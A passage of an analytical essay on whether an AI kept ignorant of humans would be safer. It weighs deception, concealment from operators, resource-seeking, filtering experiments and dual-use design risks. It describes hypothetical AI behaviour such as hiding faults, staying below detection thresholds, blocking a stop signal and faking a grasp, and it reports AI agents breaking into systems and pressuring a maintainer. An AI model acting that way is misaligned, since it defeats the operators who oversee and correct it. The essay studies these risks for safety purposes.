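The first two requirements come mainly from the worry that a detailed simulation of a person could be conscious. The third matters most for deception, and the words "partly affected" make it extremely broad. Yudkowsky thinks distant civilisations may be easier to exclude, because nobody can see any aliens and leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of the AI's picture of the world. Leaving out humans would disturb it a good deal. For example, a climate model without people would contain a steep rise in carbon dioxide with no adequate cause, and a capable system would have reason to look for one.

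For a system of known algorithms that does not improve itself, the ban could be enforced with a list of approved subjects. Human monitors would identify each new subject the system tried to model and never approve the subject of manipulating programmers. Yudkowsky thinks this might mostly work if the system never bypassed the list, even by accident. But the monitoring could require many people. He imagines a system that tries to open a new area of human modelling once a second, with a person checking each attempt. If each check took two minutes, 120 people would have to be working at all times.

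### Leaks and secrets

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even tasks that seem independent of people carry some information about the people who set them. A collection of puzzles reveals something about its designers, such as what they find difficult or interesting. It reveals more if the designers chose the puzzles for their resemblance to problems people care about. Human feedback on a system's reasoning would add still more information.

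Christiano objects that leaked information about humans could change what training favours. In his question-answering example, a system with no information about humans would have no human model to reuse for predicting their answers. But whatever leaks through artefacts will probably help it predict them, while honest answering may have no use for that knowledge. Training could therefore favour a mixture of honest answering and prediction, because the mixture uses everything the system knows.

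Even if artefacts leaked no information about people, a system could use its observations to work out how people see the world, then give answers that fit their view. Christiano thinks that hiding information cannot prevent this, because training a system to answer people's questions already gives it enough information to infer how they see things. A science-only AI that outputs only amino-acid sequences is much less exposed to this problem than one that explains its designs, because it never has to learn which explanations people accept.

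His other objection is that the plan amounts to "security through obscurity". Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows how a system works, and rely on a secret key instead. A randomly chosen 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, nothing else gives any hint of which is right, and its owner can replace it if it leaks. But facts about human psychology are connected to many other facts, a system can guess some of them from partial evidence, and no one can change them after they leak.

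Christiano is more hopeful about including other machine-learning systems in the training process to make it too complicated for the system being trained to reason about. He compares this to having a secret key or more computing power than the attacker, because the added complexity can grow along with the system. He would reconsider hiding information about humans if other approaches failed.

### Removing one topic from a language model

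The closest experiment to a science-only AI removed a much narrower subject than people from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models without documents on dual-use biology, meaning research that could be used for harm as well as good. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which excluded 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version ran some of these documents through a classifier to decide whether to remove them.

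When the filtered models rated each possible answer separately on a test of the removed knowledge, they scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 24,453 documents about the subject for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two processors. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much retraining as these safeguards. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid another safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of chosen material.

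This is good evidence for premise 1 when the premise is limited to a single topic. O'Brien and colleagues also mention that such tests could be used in safety cases, because if many different attempts to restore an ability fail, the model probably lacks the internal mechanisms for it rather than merely suppressing it. But they warn that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attack could recover. The retraining data also amounted to less than 0.06% of the original training data, and anyone able to run a hundred steps of retraining could probably run thousands more.

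O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good data. The collection they used is part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone who wanted to teach a science-only AI about people wouldn't have this problem, because text about people is plentiful.

The filtered models did well, however, when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking kept the models from doing well even with the abstract, but no combination of safeguards worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

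Filtering had thus removed the stored knowledge, but the models could still use it when somebody supplied it. The test required little more than careful reading, since the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. Using new information about people to deceive them would usually take more than finding a sentence in a passage. Rathi and Radford's strictly filtered models could repeat medical words from a question but almost never used them correctly. One model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models had no passage to read, so the two results do not conflict, but it is still unclear how much a very ignorant system could do with a page of facts about its users.

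Later work suggests that developers can make relearning harder than O'Brien and colleagues did. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the removal of individual medical words took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that actively made the model worse at medicine. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining data as one that had only been filtered. But active suppression requires examples of what to suppress, so a developer using it to remove a science-only AI's knowledge of people would have to run data about people through the system during training.

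The effect of scale is less clear. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the missing topic. Relative to their original training compute, larger models also needed less retraining to catch up. A very capable science-only AI might therefore begin with an unusually large gap in its knowledge and close it unusually fast.

### Removing people

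O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in a small share of the training documents. It seems to work less well on propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text, which do not depend on precise knowledge. They found that models other researchers had trained on text with toxic material removed did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering likewise seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

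This gives developers another reason to prefer a total ban. A developer who kept ordinary human text but removed every passage about lying and persuasion would be filtering out a narrow behaviour. The system could probably reconstruct much of that behaviour from the remaining text, since novels, court reports and customer reviews all show how people come to believe false things. Excluding all information about people is closer to excluding a domain of knowledge, but that domain is far larger than any these experiments removed.

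A filter that discards 8% of documents leaves plenty to learn from, but a filter for human models would have to discard almost everything, because nearly every document that a person wrote reveals something about how people think. The developer would do better to build a collection from machine-checked proofs, simulations and instrument readings. Even then, a few stray comments from laboratory staff might teach the model something about people. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents with occasional snippets of French, such as a quoted sentence in an English paragraph, and that the model still picked up basic French. However, a model that had never learned any human language would learn less from a comment than GPT-2 learned from a French sentence.

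The result is also hard to test. O'Brien and colleagues could ask their models biology questions in English because the models had learned English from people. A system trained on proofs and simulations couldn't read the question, so the developer couldn't infer from its failure to answer whether it could predict its reviewers. The developer would have to test it with data it can process, for example by giving a circuit-design system a table of past designs and asking which ones the factory accepted.

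### Learning about people in use

A system can meet premise 1 and still fail premise 2, because users can supply information about people that training left out. If the circuit designer reads English, an engineer who pastes in the test manual gives it something close to the abstracts in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. If it handles only circuits and numbers, it can't use the manual, but it can still use a table of accepted and rejected designs.

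The system may not need a table if it can remember what happened to its own designs. Suppose it knows that the inspection test lasts between 0 and 1,000 hours, and it submits a circuit that fails after 500 hours. The test is probably shorter than 500 hours if the circuit passes and longer if it is rejected. Each verdict halves the range, so ten designs would locate the test's length to within an hour. The system would then have built a crude human model entirely from its own results. The engineers would get a warning, since about half of the designs would fail inspection in the same odd way. The developer could also prevent the search by erasing the system's memory after each task and never telling it which designs passed.

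A very capable system would have a reason to carry out searches like this if, as Shah fears, its pursuit of resources led it to learn about the outside world. A developer who controlled every input could slow this down a great deal. But the system would be searching for the information the developer was trying to hide, and the developer would have to close every channel that could reveal that information.

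Hubinger's concern that a sandboxed model could create less restricted ones applies even if the system never thinks about people. Every method of controlling a system's learned goals has trouble extending its guarantees to models that the system creates, but Hubinger thinks the problem is particularly serious for a STEM AI. Suppose a company asks its science-only AI for a program that can learn to predict any sequence of data. This is a legitimate engineering problem that the AI can solve without knowing anything about people. The company installs the program on a server that holds its staff's email, and the program learns to predict the staff. An inspection of the original AI would find nothing wrong. To maintain the ban on human models, the developer would have to refuse requests for learning programs or restrict each program to data as narrow as the original AI's.

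## Harms that need no one to be deceived

Even if a developer could prove that a system had no model of people, they would still need premise 4 to conclude that it is safe. Premise 4 is that a misaligned system cannot cause a catastrophe without deceiving its operators. Whether that is true depends on how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe, and on what else the system, or someone using it, could do.

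### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

The best support for the premise comes from a study of the worst case, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues asked how an AI might kill everyone through nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change. They concluded that some people would most likely survive even the largest nuclear war, but a pandemic or extreme climate change could in principle kill everyone. Neither could happen by accident, and both would be immensely difficult to bring about.

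Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the key physical systems, could hide its actions until it succeeded and persuade people to help, and could carry on without human support once society had collapsed. A science-only AI would be very poor at persuading people and would struggle to stay hidden for long. In the climate scenario, for example, it would have to organise industrial-scale chemical production while evading international monitoring.

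Extinction is a much stricter standard than catastrophe, though. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Such a disease wouldn't meet his team's standard, but almost anyone would call it a catastrophe. His four requirements therefore don't show that smaller disasters need persuasion or secrecy. The AI also might not have to meet all four by itself, since a human accomplice could do the persuading and hiding.

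Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes the conclusion even for extinction. It objects that an AI already in control could demand that some people kill others, and that it could take its time. Deception would be unnecessary at that stage, but the objection assumes that the AI has won control by some other means. Making demands also requires a model of humans, so a science-only AI would probably be as bad at coercion as at lying. To threaten people effectively, it would have to know that they understand its messages, what they fear, and what they would do to avoid it.

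### Sorting harms by their route

Coercion works through people's beliefs even when those beliefs are true, so it is more useful to sort harms by whether they work through beliefs than by whether they involve deception. Some harms happen only if someone comes to believe something. Others work through physics, chemistry or computer code, and would happen whatever anyone believed. The table assumes that the system has no model of humans and never acquires one.

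| Harm | Does it work through a person's beliefs? | Effect of having no human model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted persuasion | Yes | Removes it | The system can't fit a message to someone whose beliefs and wishes it can't predict |
| Concealment from operators | Yes | Reduces it | The system can't plan to mislead its operators, but selection can still favour behaviour that they overlook |
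| An output with an unnoticed defect | Yes, because somebody trusts the output | Leaves it | The defect comes from an error about circuits, molecules or materials |
| A dangerous design used by a person | Not necessarily, since the user may know exactly what it is | Leaves it | The design works through chemistry or biology, and the user supplies any knowledge of people |
| Direct action on machines or matter | No | Leaves it | Valves, motors and software respond to commands, whatever anyone believes |
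| Pursuit of resources | Only when the resources have to come from people | Reduces it | The motive remains, but the system can't talk anyone into giving it money or access |

An unnoticed defect does harm because people believe the design is sound, but an AI's ignorance of people doesn't prevent such defects. If the simulator used to train a circuit-designing AI left out humidity, the AI could produce voltage regulators that corrode in damp weather. It would know no more about the problem than the engineers who approved them. Keeping the AI ignorant of the engineers prevents only the defects it would have hidden on purpose. It doesn't prevent defects that survive because people keep the outputs that look good, or harm the AI does because it doesn't know what people need.

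### What it is worth to remove concealment

Concealment is the harm that the argument for a science-only AI mainly addresses. Removing it would be valuable even if every other row of the table stayed the same, because developers could then learn from tests how a system will behave later. Consider a system that does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, whether or not anyone is watching. The chance that n independent test runs all come out clean is

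(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were 0.1%, a developer would see 3,000 clean runs only about 5% of the time, so a developer who did see them could be fairly confident that p is lower. But if the system behaved well only while somebody was watching, the developer would learn nothing from 3,000 clean runs about what it would do afterwards.

The calculation works only if the tests resemble real use. A system can change its behaviour after testing without hiding anything, because it meets an opportunity that the tests didn't contain. For instance, a system that would take over other computers to get more processing power looks harmless when tested on a machine with no network connection. Developers who relied on those tests and then connected it to a network would be as badly surprised as if it had deceived them.

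A harmful goal should also be easier to detect early in a system that knows nothing about people. A system that understood oversight might wait to act on the goal until checks became rare. A system that does not know anyone is checking has no such reason to wait, so it would probably act at the first opportunity, which may come while it is still weak and its developers can easily switch it off.

Seeing misbehaviour helps only if people can do something about it. Let the damage grow at a rate r up to a maximum H, and let the operators take a time t₁ to notice it and a further time t₂ to stop it. The damage is then

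min(H, r · (t₁ + t₂)).

Concealment lengthens t₁, the time operators take to notice a fault. For example, a water company might let a science-only AI run its pumps, and a fault might drain the reservoir by 1% a day. If the operators notice after two days and need one more to switch to manual control, they lose 3% of the water, which rain will replace. If the AI hid the fault until the reservoir was dry, they would lose all the water.

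The same AI might instead close a valve too quickly and burst a water main within ten seconds. If the operators need at least a minute to intervene, the main bursts whether or not the system hides anything. Removing concealment does not limit a single accident like this, in which all the harm happens in less time than t₂. It can still help afterwards, because the company can see what happened, repair the main, and install a mechanism that stops any valve from closing so fast again.

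That second chance exists only if the damage is reversible. Nobody can recall an organism that has escaped and is reproducing, and switching off the system that designed it wouldn't stop it. Irreversible harm also makes a clean test record less reassuring. A system that passed every test could still fail 0.1% of the time, which would mean about ten failures in 10,000 uses. A laboratory could tolerate ten useless proteins but not ten escapes of a dangerous organism.

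Openness is also of little use when inspectors can't understand what they are shown. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the systems biologist Jordi García Ojalvo, commenting on a study in which AI designed working viruses, says such advances don't help us understand why some genomes are viable and others are not. A developer could show inspectors the full genome of such a virus and they could still be unable to predict what it will do. They would have to build and test it, so t₁ could be long even though the system had hidden nothing.

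Removing concealment therefore helps most when a system's mistakes are slow, visible and reversible, as with an AI that proposes circuits for engineers to build and test. It helps much less when an AI controls fast machinery or produces designs that could spread by themselves.

### Dangerous designs and the people who use them

A dangerous design can do harm even if everyone involved understands it. A person might ask a chemistry model for a poison, receive one and use it. The model wouldn't have misled the user, and the user would supply the harmful purpose.

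Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues reported an early demonstration of this risk in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They took a drug-discovery model that normally helps chemists avoid toxic compounds and used it to find them instead. In six hours, the model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent as chemical weapons, according to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof, and calls for drug-discovery companies to be more alert to such misuse.

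The model needed information about molecules and their effects on the body, but it did not need a model of humans. A system can know a great deal about human lungs and nerves without being able to predict what anyone believes or does. A developer could extend the ban to human biology, but the system would then be of little use for curing illnesses, one of the main benefits Hubinger hoped for.

The 2022 result shows what a model can propose, but turning a list of predicted poisons into a weapon would take much more work. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. This is a fair objection to the most alarming reading of the result, since someone who can't make or use a known poison gains little from a list of new ones. But the objection concerns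 how much danger the model adds, which doesn't depend on whether the model understands people.

AI-designed genomes are a more recent example. A genome language model learns patterns in DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, so it is one of the existing systems most similar to a science-only AI. Researchers at Stanford University and the Broad Institute used such models to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, in a study published in *Science* in August 2026. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports that they obtained 16 working viruses whose genomes differed substantially from natural ones. Some combinations of these viruses overcame two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to similar natural viruses.

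This could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. It also shows that a model can design a working virus from knowledge of genomes, apparently without needing to know what people believe or want. Experts quoted by Science Media Centre note that the models generated thousands of genomes, but only about 5% of the designs tested in the laboratory worked, and half of the working viruses had acquired mutations. García Ojalvo considers the risk lower than with ordinary language models, because somebody has to test the designs one by one.

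Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* states that the study doesn't show that AI can design a pandemic virus. According to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*, the researchers took steps to prevent their models from designing viruses that could infect people, animals or plants. In a commentary published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University recommend leaving sensitive viral sequences out of training data. They warn that the ability to compose viral genomes now exists without the governance to steer it safely.

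Like STEM AI, Inglesby and Hanke's proposal relies on withholding knowledge from a system, but the knowledge is of dangerous viruses instead of people, which is more relevant to this kind of harm. This protection is also uncertain. A Scientific American article on the phage study raises the question of whether a model would need data on a particular family of viruses to recreate a dangerous member of it, or could extrapolate from viruses in general. Extrapolation would be harder to guard against. One expert quoted in the article says that researchers don't have a good sense of how quickly the capability is progressing.

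After the design stage, suppliers provide a further safeguard by screening orders for dangerous material. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could get around such screening, which is meant to stop people with bad intentions from ordering toxic molecules. The system doesn't need to know anything about the screening staff to do this. *From prompts to genomes* makes the related point that designed sequences can differ greatly from known ones and still work, which makes similarity weaker evidence and safety assessment more important.

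Here too, the AI's ignorance of people doesn't prevent a false belief. A supplier might think an order is harmless because it passed screening. The AI knows nothing about suppliers or screening, so any intention to deceive would be the customer's.

People are also still needed for the physical work. *CRISPR Treatments for AI-Designed Synthetic Viruses* notes that AI makes design easier, but that significant laboratory constraints remain, which take more than computational expertise to overcome. Society can therefore intervene at several points, including model release, order screening and laboratory oversight. Gavi argues for safeguards at several such stages because no single one can deal with every risk. It adds that open release makes a tool harder to control once copies are widely available.

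But the need for a human user also undermines the protection that the system's ignorance provides, because the user can supply the information about people that the developer withheld. The system might identify which molecule has a certain effect, while the user knows whom to target, whom to lie to and how to avoid suspicion. The strong claim could therefore be true of the system but imply very little about what the system and user could do together.

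Vermeer's four requirements can be divided between the user and the system in the same way. A malicious user could supply the objective, the persuasion and the secrecy, and use the system only for technical help. The system's inability to deceive would then no longer be an obstacle, though the user would still face the others that Vermeer's team identified. A science-only AI would also have trouble recognising from a request that its user meant harm, so any check on intentions would have to come from people or another system.

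Some dangerous uses don't involve a malicious user. Hubinger worries that technology produced with a STEM AI could make it much easier to build other advanced AI systems without making those systems more likely to share human goals. He describes this as a "vulnerable world" situation, a term for when new technology makes disaster too easy. For example, a science-only AI could design faster computer chips that work exactly as promised, and buyers might use them to train AI systems that nobody can control.

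Powerful technology could also give one group a decisive advantage over everyone else. Hubinger hopes that such an advantage could be used to invest heavily in making other AI systems safe. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant are less sure that this power would lead to a good outcome. They imagine that developers have solved theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, and ask how anyone would turn that success into a better future. Giving everyone, or a few people, access to a superintelligent system that doesn't encode their values would not obviously lead to a future that realises those values.

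### Machines and computer networks

A system that controls equipment can cause harm without a human user to carry out its plans. An AI that runs a water company's pumps needs data on pressure, flow and pipe strength. If it has learned the wrong objective, it can flood a street even with no information about the people who live there.

The danger grows with the number of machines a system can reach. RAND analysts warn that a single software update could turn millions of robots into physical bodies for a hostile AI. They are particularly concerned about AGI combined with highly mobile, dexterous robots that carry their own computers. They also expect robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and think established security practices could reduce the risks if properly applied. Another RAND publication describes a scenario in which an AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that supply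 water and power.

Kumar and Garrabrant think that agents operating directly in the real world are likely to need human models. A delivery robot, for instance, has to predict where pedestrians will walk. A developer who enforced a total ban on human models would therefore have to do without many of the machines in RAND's scenarios, but the safety would come from not building those machines. The ban would not protect people from a pump controller, a chemical plant or a laboratory robot that can work without predicting anyone.

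Only some attacks on computer networks involve tricking a person, for example into revealing a password or approving a change. Others exploit a mistake in code that makes a program accept a harmful command, whatever its owner believes. A model of humans makes it possible to trick people and may help an attacker guess which mistakes programmers have made, but a system that had learned only about software could still search code for errors.

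Two incidents from 2026 illustrate the difference. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, a person who decides which changes a shared program accepts. A system without a model of humans could hardly have carried out the pressure campaign, but an attack on computer systems doesn't always require one. Both incidents involved models trained on human text, so neither directly tests the argument for a science-only AI. A direct test would require a capable system that had learned about software but not about people, but software is full of names, comments and messages that people wrote for each other.

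### The pursuit of resources

A science-only AI that is extremely good at the task its developers set might also cause harm. Hubinger concedes that the best possible STEM AIs would probably be at odds with humans because of "convergent instrumental goals". These are goals, such as getting more computing power or staying switched on, that help achieve almost any other goal.

A theorem prover whose objective is to prove as many theorems as possible has a reason to acquire every machine it can, along with the electricity to run them. If it proves 100 theorems a year on one machine, it might prove 1,000 on ten. People want those machines and that electricity for other purposes, so the prover could end up competing with them without disliking them or even knowing that they exist.

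Real systems will fall short of the best possible STEM AI, and many may never develop goals of this kind. Hubinger's suggestion that any internal search should ignore long-run consequences would especially reduce the incentive to acquire resources, because the benefits of acquiring a machine usually come later. A prover that optimized only its next step would gain nothing from ordering more computers.

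If that safeguard failed, the prover's ignorance of people would still keep it from persuading an administrator to raise its budget or tricking a customer into paying for more machines. But if it had network access, it might be able to take over idle computers by exploiting errors in their software. It would have no reason to hide this from operators it knew nothing about, so they would have a good chance of noticing the extra traffic and electricity use. They could disconnect it unless it had spread faster than they could respond.

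The system might not stay ignorant, however. As Shah argued, a system that seeks resources has a reason to learn about the outside world, and people control most of the resources in it. If the prover detected that it lost machines whenever it used too much electricity, it could start to model whatever was taking them away. It could then learn to keep its electricity use below the level that prompted a response, and its operators could no longer easily see what it was doing.

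## What is lost when a system knows nothing about people

A system needs knowledge of people to deceive them, but it needs the same knowledge to notice what an instruction left out, to tell a harmless side effect from a serious one, and to understand people's corrections. Without it, a theorem prover that took over other people's computers could not tell that anyone minded. A developer who removes that knowledge gives up these protections and much of the system's usefulness.

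### A limit nobody wrote down

Suppose a company asks a science-only AI to design a fertiliser plant beside a small river. The company specifies the plant's output, the purity of the product and the highest safe pressure in the pipes, and asks for the lowest cost per tonne. The plant has to get rid of 100 megawatts of waste heat. A cooling tower would add £3 per tonne. Pumping river water through the plant and returning it warm would cost almost nothing, so the AI chooses river cooling.

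The AI can calculate exactly what this does to the water. Heat released at a rate P into a river with flow Q raises its temperature by

ΔT = P / (ρ · c · Q),

where ρ is the density of water and c is its heat capacity. At a normal flow of 5 cubic metres per second, the river warms by about 5°C. In a dry summer the flow drops to 1 cubic metre per second and the river warms by about 24°C, which would kill most of the fish. Any engineer would have assumed that the plant must not do this, so nobody thought to write it down. The AI has the correct figure, but nothing in its objective depends on it.

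The AI hasn't deceived anyone, since an engineer who looked up the summer river temperature in the design files would find the true value. But the files contain thousands of other values, and a system that doesn't know what alarms people can't pick out the alarming one to put on the first page.

The company could add a limit on the river's temperature, but the next cheapest design might then cool the plant with groundwater and dry up a nearby village's wells. If the company protected the wells, the AI might choose enormous fans whose noise kept the village awake. A powerful optimiser makes such omissions worse, because if pushing an omitted quantity further saves even a little money, the cheapest design pushes it as far as the other limits allow. *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how to automate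 writing correct ones without modelling humans.

It is hard to tell a system to avoid whatever upsets its users. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user defines. The user can press a button to signal regret, and the machine avoids futures in which anyone presses it. A future in which a burning beam kills the user before they can press the button satisfies this condition. A plant controller with a stop button could fail in a similar way without any model of humans. Pressing the button sends an electrical signal that halts production, and the controller could learn to prevent that signal without knowing that a person sends it.

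### Finding out what people mind

One remedy that doesn't require a model of humans is to penalise every side effect. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), which Shah co-wrote, argues that this rules out good side effects along with bad ones. A fertiliser plant must use land, water and fuel, and the penalty can't distinguish killing a river from moving a heap of gravel unless somebody tells the system which changes matter. Shah has also worried that a penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably stop the system from doing anything.

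The paper's own method infers something about what people want from the state of their surroundings, which they have already arranged to suit themselves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. A spotless carpet suggests that people have avoided walking on it. Suppose the carpet would stay spotless 90% of the time if people avoided it and 5% of the time if they didn't care. A robot that starts out thinking the two equally likely should then be 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%, sure that people avoid it.

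Both percentages in this calculation are predictions about what people do, so the robot needs a model of humans to make the inference. The method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* also uses a model of human behaviour to work backwards from the present state to the preferences that produced it. A design AI with such a model could learn from the village's carefully maintained wells that people value them, but it would no longer be a science-only AI.

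Systems can also learn human preferences without a special method. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) presents evidence that agents trained by reward learn the preferences of people in their environment, because knowing those preferences helps them reach their own goals. Agents trained in an environment without even simulated humans did not learn them. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's hope that artificial worlds can keep human models out. The drawback is that these agents had nothing from which to work out what people would want.

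In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recommends nearly the opposite of a science-only AI. He proposes training models of human approval and disapproval on news, history, fiction, law and philosophy, and using them to guide other systems. In engineering design, he expects these models to catch concerns people forgot to mention, include standard features by default, and drop options with very bad side effects.

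Drexler points out that predicting an event is different from predicting whether people would approve of it. The fertiliser company could therefore use one AI to design the plant and calculate that the river warms by 24°C, and a separate approval model to predict that people would object to dead fish. The design AI could still have no model of people as long as the approval model judged only finished designs. If the company trained the design AI on those judgements, it would be learning from a predictor of human approval, as OpenAI's robot hand was when it learned to fake a grasp.

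A system that knows nothing about people also has a harder time interpreting their corrections. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* cites experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how well it did compared with what they expected. Suppose an engineer expects a design worth 2 out of 10, receives one worth 4, and rewards it. Later the engineer expects an 8, receives a 7, and marks it down. A system that took both signals literally would conclude that the first design was better. To interpret them correctly, it would have to estimate what the engineer expected, which again requires a human model.

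### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

Process-level feedback, which concerns how a system reached its answer, raises a harder version of this problem. In their 2021 conversation, Shah and Garrabrant discussed iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training an AI on the work of people who use AI assistants to break hard problems into easier ones. Shah started from the view that a system's task mostly determines how much it learns about people, so a physics system would learn little about them whoever supplied the feedback. Garrabrant disagreed, arguing that the people in iterated amplification also oversee the system's reasoning, and that this oversight would bring in a good deal of information about humans even if every problem was about physics.

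Shah accepted the point. Feedback on results can contain almost no human information, since it can come from a measurement or an automatic score. But nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of human judgement, so feedback on reasoning shows a system a lot about how its overseers think. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten and add about 1% to that in a sales or marketing system, though he said he had made up the first number.

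Those guesses are compatible with the feedback adding the same amount of information about people in both cases. If the physics task alone revealed 1,000 bits about people and the marketing task revealed 900,000, oversight would add 9,000 bits to each. The marketing system's total would rise by only 1%, but 90% of the physics system's information about people would have come from its overseers. The developer of a science-only AI therefore has the most to lose from process-level feedback.

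If a system knows too little about people to explain its method to them, its developer can't distinguish between two methods that give the same answers in training. A bridge-design AI might calculate the forces in each beam, or it might rely on every bridge in its training set being made of steel. Both methods would score equally well until someone asked for a timber bridge. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit was similarly selected for its results, and it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory.

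A system trained only on results also has to use open-ended search to discover how to reason, a process Garrabrant and Shah compared to running an evolution. A wider search is more likely to find a reasoner with aims of its own. The system may also reason by steps no person would take or easily follow, which weakens the case that a science-only AI is easier to inspect. Inspectors may recognise that it is working on physics but be unable to tell whether it is doing the physics properly.

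Garrabrant concluded that closely overseen systems and science-only AIs have different kinds of risk, and said he was not confident which was more dangerous. People can guide the reasoning of a system they oversee closely, but they may be unable to tell its honest reasoning about them from manipulation. If they instead forbid a science-only AI to think about people at all, they have less influence on how it thinks about everything else. He wanted researchers to investigate both approaches because neither satisfied him and few people were working on systems without human models.

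Shah expected a system trained this way to learn something about people, but thought its overseers could watch it well enough to prevent manipulation. He judged a plan based on oversight to be more than a hundred times as likely to work as one based on STEM AI, and said he would not put resources into STEM AI. He still thought it was worthwhile to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

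Shah's comparison of the risks depends on how capable the system is. For a system somewhat smarter than humans, he considered STEM AI the lower risk, because it would be unlikely to manage a treacherous turn. For a system far beyond human level, he was much more afraid of STEM AI, because it could learn about people very quickly once it had a reason to, and nobody would have taught it to help them. With process-level feedback, developers could at least hope they had produced a system that was really trying to do what they wanted. A developer who accepts this view faces the difficulty of stopping the use of STEM AI before it passes from the first range into the second, and Shah did not say where the boundary lies.

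Some feedback on reasoning may not reveal much about people. Garrabrant suggested that developers could build in general principles of good decision-making without letting in much information about humans. He also thought that iterated amplification, used on physics problems, should work about as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the human overseers. Theorem proving already has similar feedback, because a mechanical checker examines every step of a proof and its conclusion. But the checker can only establish that a step is valid, not whether the prover had a sensible reason to try it, and most of science and engineering has no such checker.

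### How useful a science-only AI could be

In comments on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, Shah argued that avoiding human models necessarily costs a lot of performance. He imagined all the behaviours that an AI system could have, only a few of which its developers want. Each bit of information about the desired behaviour halves the number that remain. If there are N possible behaviours at the start, then after k bits there are

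N / 2ᵏ.

On this view, the most useful systems obtain and correctly interpret the most information about what people want. But a system with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, so it has the human model that the developers hoped to avoid. A system with less of this information will be less useful. Shah compared the voice assistant Siri, as it was then, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

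The argument is stronger for a personal assistant than for a protein designer. Proteins use 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁴³², possible sequences. A chemist who specified a target shape and a binding strength might supply 400 bits of information, which would leave about four billion candidates. Nearly all of that information concerns chemistry, and the system could use it without learning who wanted the protein or why. The choice among the remaining candidates could still matter a great deal, for instance if some of them made patients ill. Shah allowed that a tool with a formal specification might be an exception, but thought its usefulness would have an upper limit.

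Shah made a related point about safety techniques that appear not to need human models, such as containing a system or limiting its impact. Their supporters argue only that the techniques keep a system safe. He claimed that developers would still have to give the system a human model to make it useful.

Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated much of this in their essay. They say it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. Somebody would have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that make no reference to people, either by hand or with other systems that don't model humans. They also allow that human models might improve performance because developers may want to copy some of the ways people think. They do not claim that their case for the research is decisive. It requires only a reasonable chance that somebody will build a very capable science-only AI, even if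 other systems are more useful.

Shah doubted that the chance was large enough. Developers would have to be able to accept a less useful system, and he saw two ways that could happen. Either the world would coordinate very strongly, or one group would leap far ahead and use its AI to get into a position to stop others from building more dangerous systems. In the second case, the AI could not consider how society would respond to the plan, so people would have to devise the plan themselves and use the AI for specific new technologies. Shah thought this would be particularly hard, though he admitted he was relying mostly on intuition.

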